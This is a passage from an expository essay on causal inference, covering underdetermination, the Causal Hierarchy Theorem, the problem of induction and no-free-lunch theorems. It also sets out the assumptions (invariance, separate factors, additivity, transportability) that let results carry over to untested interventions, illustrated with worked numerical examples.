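The small number of experiments needed to find the graph can mislead, as the same bell shows. Randomising all 20 switches and watching the bell tests all 20 arrows in one experiment, but that experiment consists of many trials. Hyttinen and colleagues require the randomisation to give every combination of values of the randomised variables some chance of occurring, and they ignore sample size. If a fair coin sets each switch, the bell rings about once in a million trials, and the learner needs about 3.1 million trials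 for a 95% chance of hearing it at least once. Eberhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "combinatorial rather than statistical".

Testing one switch at a time can be even worse. If the other 19 normally stay off, the bell never rings, and the learner will conclude that no switch affects it, however often it repeats the tests.

### Whether sparse systems make testing easy

Someone might object that real systems differ from this bell because most things depend directly on only a few others, so a learner could find those few and ignore the rest. *DODO* (2025), a paper on learning causal structure from a limited number of interventions, supports the premise. It cites evidence that causal networks in biology and social life are typically sparse, meaning that they have few direct causal links for their size.

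Sparse graphs take fewer experiments to learn. Suppose 1,000 variables form a chain in which each affects only the next, with no hidden causes. Observing the chain shows which variables are neighbours, and one experiment that randomises every second variable then gives the direction of every arrow. Counting the observation as an experiment, that makes two instead of ten. Addanki and colleagues cite a more general result that the number of experiments depends on how many groups the variables must be divided into so that no arrow joins two in the same group. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, and a chain of any length needs just two groups.

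An experimenter can also get by with fewer experiments by choosing each one based on the result of the last. Choo and Shiragur describe a method that randomises one variable at a time and needs at most about log N times as many experiments as it would take to confirm the graph if it were already known. Trying to learn only some of the arrows may not reduce the number of experiments. They construct graphs in which a single experiment would confirm a chosen set of arrows, but a learner who doesn't know the graph may have to randomise the variable on at least one end of every arrow in the set.

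Sparsity can also shrink the table of outcomes. Suppose the learner knows that the bell responds without randomness and depends on at most three of the 20 switches, but not which ones. Testing about 1,230 randomly chosen settings, instead of all one million or so, then gives a 99% chance of identifying the rule exactly. Any two different rules of this kind together involve at most six switches and disagree on some pattern of those six, so tests that include every pattern of every six switches rule out all but the correct rule. There are 38,760 ways to choose six switches and 64 patterns for each choice, and 1,230 random settings will very probably include them all.

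*Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies interventions on a random share of the variables, one at a time, and allows for hidden common causes. In dense random graphs, where any two variables have a fixed chance of sharing an arrow, the expected fraction of arrows whose direction remains wrong falls towards zero as the graph grows, roughly halving each time the number of variables doubles. In sparse graphs, this fraction stays below a fixed limit but does not fall towards zero. The bound on the number of wrong arrows grows in proportion to the number of variables in both cases, but a dense graph has far more arrows in total, so the wrong ones make up a smaller fraction.

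In simulations with up to 2,000 variables, the error rate also became more predictable as graphs grew, except in networks dominated by a few highly connected variables. So an experimenter who can accept some mistakes may not need to intervene on everything. The guarantee requires every effect of an intervention to be large enough to detect, a condition the bell's 20 switches would not meet, and it doesn't apply to systems with feedback.

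For a system of 1,000 variables with hidden causes and filtered data, the method of Hou and colleagues takes 1,000 experiments and up to 2.5 million statistical tests to get every arrow right. They prove that any method that relies on such tests needs about half a million of them in the worst case.

The objection is weakest where it infers, from networks being typically sparse, that a particular variable has few causes. A network of 1,000 variables with 2,000 arrows is sparse, yet 20 of those arrows could point at one variable, and that variable could behave like the bell. Incomplete testing can also make a network look sparser than it is, since experiments that change one thing at a time miss any effect that needs two changes together. Even a variable with three causes can respond to just one of their eight combinations. Methods that predict the effects of combined interventions from single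 ones have to assume something about the form of the rule, and sparsity doesn't supply that assumption.

Assuming sparsity is reasonable for many systems, and a learner that can run only a limited number of experiments often has to make some assumption of this kind. But if it wrongly assumes that at most three switches matter, it will try its 1,230 settings, hear nothing and conclude that the bell never rings, unless those settings happen to include the one with all 20 switches on. The chance of that is about one in 850.

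## Why the data leave several theories standing

If a learner tries 1,230 settings of the 20 switches and never hears the bell, its results fit both a bell that never rings and one that needs every switch, even if its records and arithmetic are correct. This is called underdetermination. Two or more theories fit all the data but disagree about something not yet tested. It arises with both observations and experiments. Underdetermination does not show that no way of learning is better than any other, though some philosophers and computer scientists have concluded that it does.

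### Two lamps that always match

Suppose two lamps, X and Y, are each lit half the time, and nobody has ever seen one lit without the other. Perhaps X sets Y, through a sensor that switches Y on whenever X is on. Perhaps Y sets X, or a hidden timer sets both. All three theories predict the same record, with both lamps lit on half the nights and both dark on the rest. They disagree about what would happen if someone unscrewed a bulb:

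| Theory | Y is lit after do(X = 0) | X is lit after do(Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| X sets Y | never | half the time |
| Y sets X | half the time | never |
| A hidden timer sets both | half the time | half the time |

Another thousand nights of watching would add another thousand matching pairs, which all three theories predict.

The number of theories grows quickly with the number of lamps. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) considers n variables that always match because one is random and each of the others copies exactly one other variable. There are nⁿ⁻¹ ways to arrange the copying, which is nine for three lamps and a billion for ten. All of these arrangements produce the same observations, but any two give different results for at least one intervention.

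### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Lamps that match perfectly are an extreme case, but Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that messier data don't usually reveal the causes either. Following Pearl, they sort questions into three layers: seeing, doing and imagining. The example of the shorts showed how seeing and doing differ. Imagining covers counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it.

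According to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, for almost all causal models, complete knowledge of one layer does not settle every question in the layer above. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

For any causal model of two or more variables, another model matches its observations exactly but predicts a different result for some intervention. If some variables in the first model affect others, the second can explain the whole pattern by one hidden cause, with none of the observed variables affecting each other. If none of the variables in the first model affect each other, the second can add an effect that does not show up in the observations.

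Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of such an invisible effect. Half the patients in a hospital's records took a drug, and half of each group recovered. The obvious theory is that the drug does nothing. But the records would look the same if there were four equally common types of patient:

| Takes the drug? | Recovers without it? | Recovers with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
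| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

The patients in the last row would recover if they took the drug, but they never take it. Giving everyone the drug would raise the recovery rate to 75%, while under the obvious theory the rate would stay at 50%.

Observations can still tell us something about effects, even when they can't determine them exactly. In this hospital, a quarter of all patients took the drug and recovered, and another quarter took it and did not. If everyone took it, the recovery rate would therefore be between 25% and 75%, so the records alone rule out a rate of 90%. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem is not a general impossibility result, because observations combined with assumptions about the system often do give an answer. The theorem means that those assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the observations.

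Even complete testing would leave open some questions about what would have happened under a different action, though these matter less for choosing actions. Suppose half of all patients recover and half die, whether or not they take a certain drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have lived. Every possible trial gives a 50% recovery rate in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to see the same patient both with and without the drug.

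### One hundred possible wires

Emadi also measures how much a learner can miss by only observing. Suppose there are 21 lamps, with one at the top, ten in a middle row and ten in a bottom row. The top lamp comes on at random half the time, and each middle lamp copies it. Each bottom lamp comes on only if all the middle lamps wired to it are on and the top lamp is on too. Each of the 10 × 10 = 100 possible wires between the middle and bottom rows can be present or absent, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible wiring diagrams, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

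Someone who only watches will see all 21 lamps go on and off together, whatever the wiring. If a fair coin decided whether to include each wire, no learner that only watches has more than a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of predicting all the interventions correctly, which is the chance of guessing 100 coin tosses in a row. Even if asked only how likely a given bottom lamp is to be dark when someone switches off a given middle lamp, the learner will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on average. The true answer is 100% if a wire connects the two lamps and 50% if not, and the learner cannot tell which by watching.

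Ten million nights of watching would not rule out any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible diagrams, but the learner can find the right one by intervening. If it switches off one middle lamp, every bottom lamp wired to that lamp goes dark, and the others still come on half the time. Ten such settings, one for each middle lamp, show which of the 100 possible wires exist. Fewer would not always be enough, because each setting gives at most ten yes-or-no results. If the learner also holds the top lamp on, one trial of each setting is enough, or ten trials in all.

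The problem doesn't depend on perfect matching, though that makes this example unusually stark. Emadi also considers systems in which every combination of values sometimes occurs and no effects cancel out. The observations can then fit as many as n! theories, one for each order in which the n variables might affect one another. For 21 variables, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ theories.

### Tested and untested settings

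The ten trials determine the wiring only because the learner already knows that a bottom lamp lights only when all the middle lamps wired to it are lit. From this rule it can work out what would happen if it switched off any two or three middle lamps together. Without that knowledge, several theories would still fit the results of its experiments, just as several fit its observations.

Suppose a bell has three switches, A, B and C, and so eight settings. The learner has tried six of them, and the bell stayed silent each time. It has not yet tried A and B together, either with C or without. Four rules fit its results:

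| Rule | A and B on, C off | A, B and C on |
|---|---|---|
| The bell never rings | silent | silent |
| It rings only when all three are on | silent | rings |
| It rings when A and B are on, unless C is on | rings | silent |
| It rings whenever A and B are on | rings | rings |

Repeating the six tests a thousand times would not eliminate any of the four rules. In general, k untested settings leave 2ᵏ possible rules if there are two possible outcomes and each setting always gives the same one.

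When a variable is continuous, the gaps are even wider. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) prove this for interventions outside the range of the data in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*. Suppose a learner knows exactly how blood pressure responds to every dose of a drug from 0 to 100 milligrams, and knows that the response has no sudden jumps. It still can't predict the effect of doses between 110 and 120 milligrams. For any prediction it makes, and any size of error, some continuous curve fits everything it knows and makes the prediction wrong by at least that much. Limiting how steep the curve can be would help, but only near the tested range. If blood pressure can change by at most 0.1 points per milligram, two curves that agree up to 100 milligrams are at most 4 points apart at 120 milligrams, but can be up to 20 points apart at 200.

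Christiansen and colleagues also prove that a learner can know the effect of X on Y exactly and still fail if there are no limits on how someone might later set X. Suppose the learner knows that a drug raises heart rate by one beat per milligram. Illness also raises heart rate, but the records do not include how ill each patient was. A new doctor then scores each patient's illness on her own scale and gives that many milligrams of the drug. Illness now affects both the dose and the heart rate, so this is not a clean intervention, but doctors often set doses this way.

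Let H be the doctor's score, and let illness raise heart rate by H/σ, where σ depends on the scale she uses. Her doses are X = H, so among her patients

Y = X + H/σ + noise = (1 + 1/σ) × X + noise.

σ cannot be worked out from the old records, because they contain only the effects of the illness and never the score. If σ is 10, the best prediction is that heart rate rises by 1.1 beats for each extra milligram she prescribes. The predicted rise is 2 beats if σ is 1, and 11 if σ is 0.1. With any slope other than the drug's true effect, the error can be arbitrarily large, depending on σ. Predicting with the true effect keeps the error within a fixed limit, although for every value of σ some other slope would have done better.

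### Hume, Goodman and Wolpert

Philosophers knew of this problem long before anyone wrote about causal models. In 1739 David Hume asked what justifies us in expecting unobserved things to resemble observed ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, gives the example of bread, which we expect to nourish us tomorrow because it always has.

Hume argued that nothing could justify this expectation without circular reasoning. Logic alone can't, because there is no contradiction in supposing that tomorrow's bread will be poisonous. Experience can't either, because arguing that such expectations have usually come true, and so will continue to, relies on an expectation of the same kind. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that we can suppose without contradiction that our predictions will usually fail, not just sometimes.

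In the 1950s Nelson Goodman found a further difficulty, which remains even if we grant that the future will resemble the past. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* defines an object as "grue", a word he invented, if and only if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or it is blue and nobody has. Suppose we have looked at 1,000 emeralds and all were green. All 1,000 were then also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" each have 1,000 instances and no exceptions. The second generalisation predicts that the next emerald will be blue, and it could be true without any emerald changing colour. We cannot choose between the two by assuming that the pattern will continue, because the emeralds fit both patterns. Goodman concluded that instances do not support every generalisation they fit.

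The computer scientist David Wolpert formalised a similar worry in the 1990s. The simplest version of his no-free-lunch theorem concerns a finite number of cases, each with one of two outcomes. A learning algorithm sees the outcomes of some cases and predicts the rest. If every possible assignment of outcomes is given equal weight, any algorithm gets exactly half of the unseen cases wrong on average.

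With the three-switch bell, for example, a learner that predicts silence for both untested settings is right twice under one of the four rules, once under two of them, and never under the last. A learner that predicts a ring for both gets the same scores under different rules, and so does any other learner.

Wolpert took this to mean that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average, including absurd ones. In cross-validation, researchers hold back part of their data and choose the algorithm that predicts that part best. By Wolpert's reasoning, choosing the algorithm that predicts it *worst* works just as well, on average, for cases outside the data. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) concedes that it may be difficult to construct a case in which a scientist using cross-validation does worse than a rival who chooses among the same algorithms in another way.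 But it argues that there must be "as many" such cases, weighted by performance, as cases in which the scientist does better.

### The argument for unavoidable risk

These results support an argument that every learner in this position runs some risk of settling on a wrong theory:

1. The learner has not tested every setting.
2. At least two theories fit all its results and disagree about some untested setting.
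3. The results do not favour either of these theories over the other.
4. The learner nevertheless acts on one of them, so something other than the results must decide which.
5. Whatever decides it would pick the wrong theory in some possible world that gives the same results.
6. The learner cannot rule out that it lives in such a world.

A learner cannot test every intervention if its world contains a sun it can't move or 20 drugs with too many possible combinations to try. Each untested intervention could have more than one outcome, so several theories fit the data unless the learner's assumptions exclude all but one.

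Probability theory supports the third. By Bayes' rule, when a learner with results D compares theories T₁ and T₂,

P(T₁ | D) / P(T₂ | D) = [P(D | T₁) / P(D | T₂)] × [P(T₁) / P(T₂)].

If both theories gave the results the same probability, the fraction in the first square brackets is 1, and the odds between the theories don't change. A learner that starts out thinking "green" 99 times as likely as "grue" will still think so after seeing 1,000 emeralds.

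The fourth premise does not apply to a learner that acts only in ways it has already tested. Such a learner gives up every untested action that might be better, and it still depends on the rest of the world staying the same. Any other learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some theories over others that fit the data equally well.

The fifth premise doesn't need Wolpert's averages. Sterkenburg and Grünwald replace his theorem with a weaker one that doesn't use them: for any algorithm that goes by the data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimum worst-case error for a learner that only observes. Suppose two theories fit everything the learner could observe but disagree about 40% of the interventions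 it might face. Wherever they disagree, its prediction must contradict at least one of them. So if one of the two is true, and the learner is unlucky about which, it will be wrong about at least 20% of the interventions on average.

The argument seems sound so far, but it shows only that error is possible, not how likely it is. The odds against "grue" might be 99 to 1 or a trillion to one. Most objections to the argument are really about these odds.

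### Is the world drawn evenly from all possibilities?

Wolpert's theorem gives every assignment of outcomes the same weight. With equal weights, seeing green emeralds gives no reason to expect another green one, though such weights may seem fair when one knows nothing. There are 2¹⁰⁰¹ ways to colour 1,001 emeralds green or blue. If the first 1,000 are green, two ways remain, and they have equal weight, so the next emerald is as likely to be blue as green. The same would be true after a billion green ones. George Boole made the same point in 1854 about drawing balls from a bag.

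Giving everything equal weight thus amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned. Another even-handed method is to give equal weight to every possible *proportion* of green emeralds, from 0% to 100%. The probability that the next emerald is green is then 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. Someone who knew nothing would have no reason to choose the first method over the second.

Wolpert replied that people who think their algorithm suits the world must show that it does before they can claim a formal justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert needs a justification too, because his equivalence claim depends on the even weighting and he has given no good reason to accept that weighting. They are right. Without it, he has no support for the claim that choosing the worst algorithm is as good as choosing the best.

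But the objection does not affect the argument in the last section, which never assumed that all theories were equally likely. Nor does it affect the step from seeing to doing in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which holds for every model, however one weights them. Emadi's figure of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ does depend on the weighting. A learner with good reason to expect few wires could do much better than that, although the improvement would come from that reason and not from watching the lamps.

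### Do simpler theories deserve more weight?

Most people would call "all emeralds are grue" a contrived theory and say that a sensible learner should prefer simple ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends a precise version of this view against the no-free-lunch theorems. It recommends the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's method, which assumes that the world has some structure without specifying what kind. Roughly, the method gives each theory a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it.

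Halving a theory's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it deals well with arbitrary exceptions. Suppose a bell has 20 switches, and a theory says it rings at only one arbitrary setting. Picking out that setting from about a million takes 20 bits, so the theory gets about a millionth of the weight of "the bell never rings". A learner can reasonably ignore any one such exception, although the million or so theories like this together weigh about as much as the simple theory.

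Preferring simple theories helps less when the rival theories are also simple. "The bell rings when every switch is on" is a short rule, and the learner with 1,230 tests failed to find it. Simplicity does not help at all with the two lamps, because "X sets Y" and "Y sets X" are equally long.

A theory's simplicity also depends on the language used to state it. Goodman imagined a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue and observed before now, or green and not. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if observed before now, and otherwise bleen", and our theory would seem contrived to them. Defenders of Solomonoff's method can reply that translating between two programming languages changes the length of any program by at most a fixed amount, which enough evidence will outweigh. This reply works when the evidence bears on the choice between theories.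 But when two theories predict every result equally well, the evidence never shifts the odds between them, so the effect of the language remains.

Preferring simple theories also raises Hume's question of why the simpler theory should be true. The usual answer, that simple theories have done well so far, is itself an induction. The preference is still sensible, and nobody has a better policy that works as widely. It lowers the risk of error if the world is simple when described in the learner's language.

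### When the rivals agree about what matters

A learner does not always need to know which theory is true. For example, unscrewing lamp Y's bulb will darken it under all three theories of the lamps. Underdetermination matters for a decision only if the remaining theories predict different results for at least one of the actions under consideration.

Khanzadeh and colleagues turn this into a procedure. It starts with a set of candidate theories that fit the data and a limit on the resources an intervention can use. It looks for an intervention within the limit for which two candidates predict different results, carries it out, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until no intervention within the limit would separate the remaining candidates. If the true theory was in the original set, every remaining candidate now makes the same predictions as the true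 theory for every permitted intervention within the limit, including untried ones.

The researchers tested the procedure on neural networks that classify images of three handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two matters, and the network has to report whether that digit is 5 or more. In the training images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green. Networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers changed a single digit or its colour, the networks were wrong 26% of the time, judged by the digits' shapes, because they had learned to use colour. More images from the same source would not have revealed this, since a network that used colour and one that used shape would give the same answers on them.

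The researchers then applied the procedure to 18 networks, changing colours and swapping digits. It needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to determine, to within five percentage points of output probability, what a network would do under every permitted change up to a set size. The candidates included the true description of the network for 96% of the images. In all 1,728 runs on those images, the procedure reached a verdict that was correct for every permitted intervention.

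The results were much worse when the true description was missing from the candidates. The researchers built three networks in which the signal from the first digit bypassed an internal unit that every candidate theory relied on. Setting that unit changed nothing, though every candidate predicted that it would. The procedure didn't discover this because it runs only tests on which the candidates disagree. When the researchers allowed it to set the unit and raised the limit on testing, 97% of runs ended with an invalid guarantee and no sign that anything was wrong. Twenty more interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of the invalid guarantees.

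Rival theories can make the same predictions about everything that matters, and a learner can sometimes prove that they do. But the proof covers only the theories that somebody thought to include. A learner that relies on it should set aside part of its budget for tests where all its theories predict the same result, since only those tests can reveal that they are all wrong.

### Assumptions and the risk they carry

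The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks Hume was wrong to write as though all predictions rested on one assumption, that nature is uniform. Every prediction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. Someone who knows that traces of chromium make emeralds green can expect the next emerald to be green without a view on whether nature is uniform. Chemists learned about chromium from other observations, with the help of other assumptions that need reasons too, so the demand for reasons never quite ends. But people can examine and argue about a specific assumption in a way they can't with the uniformity of nature.

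Sterkenburg and Grünwald apply this idea to machine learning. They say that many standard algorithms take as input both the data and a class of theories that the user thinks worth considering. One can then ask whether an algorithm does well relative to that class. This test justifies cross-validation but not choosing the worst predictor.

A learner cannot always check its assumptions with the data it has. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves this for inferring counterfactuals from experiments. No amount of experimental data could verify an assumption strong enough to justify such inferences in general, even if the learner knows the order in which the variables occur. Data can still refute some assumptions, as a single ring would refute the theory that a bell never rings.

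The objections therefore leave a risk whose size depends on how good the learner's assumptions are. Suppose a learner facing 20 switches has good grounds to be 95% sure that at most three matter. If at most three do, 1,230 random tests give it a 99% chance of finding the rule. Its overall risk of ending up with a wrong rule is then at most 5% + 95% × 1%, or about 6%. Ten times as many tests would make the 1% negligible but might do little to reduce the 5%, because they would probably still fail to ring a bell that needs all 20 switches.

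## Assumptions that carry results to untested interventions

A learner needs specific assumptions to predict the results of untried actions. For example, if it assumes that each drug multiplies the odds of recovery by a fixed amount, it can predict what two drugs will do together from their separate effects. A general belief that the world is fairly orderly isn't enough to make that prediction. Specific assumptions can reduce the number of tests needed from a million to a couple of dozen, but if they are false, the predictions can be badly wrong.

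### Rules that stay the same

Predictions of this kind depend on invariance, which means that a causal rule stays the same when other parts of the system change. The man with the shorts buys an ice cream on 90% of sunny days whether he or a coin chose his clothes, and he kept doing so after he moved north. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, include invariance in their definition of a causal model. Each rule describes one mechanism, which they assume stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. One can therefore calculate the result of setting X by replacing only the rule for X.

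Without invariance, the results of one experiment would not help predict the results of another. If making the man wear shorts could change how he responds to sunshine, we could not use his past purchases on sunny days to predict what he would buy while wearing them.

Many rules are invariant only within limits. A spring may stretch one centimetre for every kilogram hung from it, but a heavy enough weight will deform it, and the rule will no longer hold.

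Invariance is also not enough to predict the effect of combining two interventions that a learner has tried separately. As with the shorts and the hat, the learner needs a further assumption about how the effects combine.

### Interventions with separate factors

A gardener finds that half her seeds sprout if she does nothing, 80% if she soaks them and 60% if she warms them. She has never done both. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues show what she can conclude if each treatment acts through its own factor. Write p(x; a, b) for the probability of outcome x, where a is 1 if she soaks the seeds and 0 if not, and b is 1 if she warms them and 0 if not. The assumption is that

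p(x; a, b) ∝ f(x; a) × g(x; b).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one has to rescale the right-hand side to make the probabilities add up to 1. Soaking can change f but not g, and warming can change g but not f. The gardener doesn't need to know either function, because they cancel out:

p(x; 1, 0) × p(x; 0, 1) / p(x; 0, 0) ∝ f(x; 1) g(x; 0) × f(x; 0) g(x; 1) / [f(x; 0) g(x; 0)] = f(x; 1) g(x; 1) ∝ p(x; 1, 1).

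Her three results therefore predict the fourth:

| Treatment | Fails to sprout | Sprouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Soaking | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Warming | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both, before rescaling | 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.96 |
| Both, after rescaling | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The same calculation is simpler in terms of odds. An untreated seed's odds of sprouting are 1 to 1. Soaking multiplies the odds by 4 and warming multiplies them by 1.5. Both together multiply them by 6, which gives odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%.

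If each of 20 on/off switches multiplies the outcome by its own factor, the learner needs to test one setting with every switch off and 20 settings with a single switch on. It can work out each switch's factor from those 21 settings, then combine the factors to predict the outcome for all 1,048,576 settings.

Small errors in the 21 results can become large errors in the predictions. To predict the odds with every switch on, the learner multiplies the 20 single-switch odds together and divides by the baseline odds 19 times. If its estimate of the baseline odds is 5% too high, its prediction will be too low by a factor of about 2.5. The learner should therefore measure the baseline much more carefully than any other result.

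A learner that suspects an interaction can relax the assumption. Suppose that switches A and B might interact, and so might B and C, but A and C don't. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues show that six of the eight settings are then enough. For example, the result with all three switches on follows from

p(x; 1, 1, 1) ∝ p(x; 1, 1, 0) × p(x; 0, 1, 1) / p(x; 0, 1, 0),

which is the earlier formula with B left on throughout. If any two of 20 switches might interact, but there are no further interactions among three or more, the learner needs every setting with at most two switches on. There are 211 of these.

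The method also requires positivity, which means that any outcome possible under one setting must be possible under all of them. The bell that rings only when all 20 switches are on breaks this condition. It never rings at the baseline or with a single switch on, so the formula for the probability of a ring gives zero divided by zero. A learner could replace the zeros with tiny probabilities, but its answer would then depend on which ones it chose.

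Even when the positivity condition holds, the factors may not be separate. Perhaps soaked seeds rot in the warmth, and only 10% sprout after both treatments. The gardener's first three results would be the same, so she would still predict 86%.

The method works even if the system contains feedback or hidden causes. In simulations based on cell biology where the system had separate factors, it did better than a method that assumed a causal graph without feedback. It did worse than that method when the simulated system followed such a graph.

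### Effects that add up

Sometimes a learner has plenty of records in which people combined several actions, but hidden causes confound those records. For example, a shop might tend to send emails in weeks when new stock arrives and run adverts near holidays, and new stock and holidays raise sales anyway. An analyst has records of the emails, adverts and sales, but not of the stock or holidays. The shop has also run two experiments, one in which a coin flip decided each week whether to send emails, and another in which a coin flip decided whether to run adverts.

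These are the average sales in weeks that had both emails and adverts:

| Who chose | Average weekly sales |
|---|---|
| The shop chose both | $129,000 |
| A coin chose the emails, the shop chose the adverts | $126,000 |
| The shop chose the emails, a coin chose the adverts | $123,000 |
| A coin chose both | never tried |

When coin flips decide which weeks get emails, average sales are $3,000 lower, because weeks with emails no longer have more than their share of new stock. When coin flips decide which weeks get adverts, average sales are $6,000 lower, because weeks with adverts are no longer so often near holidays. If the effects are additive, the analyst can subtract both amounts and predict sales of $120,000 when coin flips decide both.

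Suppose recorded sales average $106,000 in weeks with neither emails nor adverts, and the same method corrects this to $115,000. By the corrected figures, emails and adverts together raise sales by $5,000 a week. A simple comparison of the records would have given $23,000.

Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025), in *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, prove that this works for any number of actions if

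Y = f₁(A₁, C₁) + f₂(A₂, C₂) + … + noise,

where each A is an action and each C is a hidden cause that affects that action and the outcome. The functions can take any form, so emails may work better in weeks with new stock. But emails must not change the effect of adverts, and a hidden cause must not influence more than one action. With K actions, the analyst adds up the averages from the K experiments and subtracts the average from the unmanipulated records K − 1 times. For the shop, that is 126 + 123 − 129 = 120.

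Kekić and colleagues tested the method on 100 randomly generated systems, each with five actions. With a million cases from each source, its error was close to that of a model trained on joint experiments, which set all five actions at once, and much lower than that of a model trained only on observations. But it needed more than ten times as much data as the joint-experiment model to reach similar accuracy, so it is most useful when joint experiments are very expensive or impossible.

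The effects in these simulations were always additive, so the results are no evidence about how often real effects are. Kekić and colleagues cite research suggesting that the effects of many drug combinations are roughly additive unless the drugs interact in some specific way. They also cite a study in which additive models underestimated the risk of extinction because threats to wildlife often make one another worse. A shop that suspects its emails and adverts interact can randomise those two together and assume additivity only for its other kinds of marketing.

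The effects of two switches are not additive if a bell rings only when exactly one of them is on. A learner that has seen each switch on alone, but never both, might add the two effects and predict a ring with probability 2, which is impossible. The theorem of Kekić and colleagues does not cover this case because it requires every combination of actions to occur in the records. If the records include days with both switches on, and there are no hidden causes, they already show that the bell stays silent, and the method predicts this correctly.

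The method goes wrong if the hidden causes interact. Suppose each switch has its own battery, charged on half of all days, and the bell rings when exactly one switch is both on and charged. A caretaker tends to use the switches with charged batteries, so a switch he turns on is charged 80% of the time. When he turns both on, the bell rings 32% of the time. If a coin sets one switch and he sets the other, the bell rings on 50% of the days when both are on. The method predicts 50% + 50% − 32% = 68% for days when coins turn both on, but the true figure is 50%.

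Whether effects add up also depends on the scale. If the gardener had added percentage points, she would have predicted that 50 + 30 + 10 = 90% of soaked and warmed seeds would sprout, instead of 86%. If soaking and warming each raised the rate from 50% to 80%, adding would give an impossible 110%, while multiplying the odds would give 94%. Assuming that two treatments don't interact is therefore not enough to make a prediction unless one also specifies whether their effects add percentage points, multiply odds or combine in some other way.

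### Filling the gaps in a table of trials

A laboratory may have tested thousands of drugs, but each on only a few types of cell. Squires, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Imputation via Synthetic Interventions*, call the task of predicting the missing results causal imputation. Their method looks for a mixture of other drugs that has the same effects as the drug in question. Suppose these numbers are the changes that three drugs cause in the activity of some gene:

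| Drug | Cell type 1 | Cell type 2 | Cell type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| R | 3 | 8 | not tested |

In the first two cell types, the effect of R is the average of the effects of P and Q. If the same is true in the third, R will have an effect of 5 there.

This reasoning is valid if a few hidden features determine all the effects and R has no relevant feature that P and Q lack. To predict a drug's effect on a cell type, one multiplies the drug's level of each feature by the cell type's sensitivity to that feature, then adds the products. The prediction fails if R also binds to a receptor that only the third cell type has, and one could not detect this from the results for the first two.

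On a public data set of gene activity, the method accounted for 89% of the variation in the results it had to predict, compared with 83% for the best standard method. *General Causal Imputation via Synthetic Interventions* (Jiralerspong et al., 2024) extended the method to a more complex model of the hidden features, and the extended version did at least as well as the original.

### Moving a result to a new population

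The new case may be a familiar action in an unfamiliar place. Suppose a drug helps 20% of young patients and 60% of old ones. Researchers tested it in a city where 80% of patients are young, and found that it helped 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28% of them. A second city, where only 30% of patients are young, wants to know what to expect. Its doctors have not run a trial, but they know their patients' ages. Pearl and Bareinboim give the formula

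P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z),

where the sum runs over the age groups z, and the asterisk marks the new population. The effect in each age group comes from the trial, and the share of each age group comes from the second city. The drug should help 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48% of patients there.

The formula assumes that the drug works equally well for people of the same age in both cities. This assumption may be reasonable for age, but Pearl and Bareinboim show that it can fail for a variable that is only correlated with age, such as language skill.

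Suppose the trial recorded whether patients were fluent in a second language but not how old they were. In the trial city, half the patients are old, and 80% of the old and 20% of the young are fluent. The drug helps 60% of old patients and 20% of young ones, whether or not they are fluent, so it helps 52% of fluent patients and 28% of the others. In the second city, 65% of patients are fluent. Weighting the trial's results for fluent and non-fluent patients by their shares in the second city gives an estimate of 0.65 × 52% + 0.35 × 28% ≈ 44%.

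There are at least two possible reasons for the higher fluency in the second city. If the cities have the same mix of ages but half the young people in the second city are fluent, the drug will help 40% of patients there. If fluency is as common at each age as in the trial city but 75% of the second city's patients are old, the drug will help 50%. The formula gives the wrong answer in both cases, and we can't tell from the fluency records which explanation is true.

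A different formula applies if the drug changes z. Suppose that 80% of people who took a drug in a trial developed low blood pressure, and that half of them recovered, compared with 10% of the rest, so the overall recovery rate was 42%. In a new population, only 40% of people who take the drug develop low blood pressure. If the populations differ only in how blood pressure responds to the drug, and nothing hidden affects both who takes it and their blood pressure, then 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% should recover. The doctors need to know how common low blood pressure is among people who take the drug, not in the whole population.

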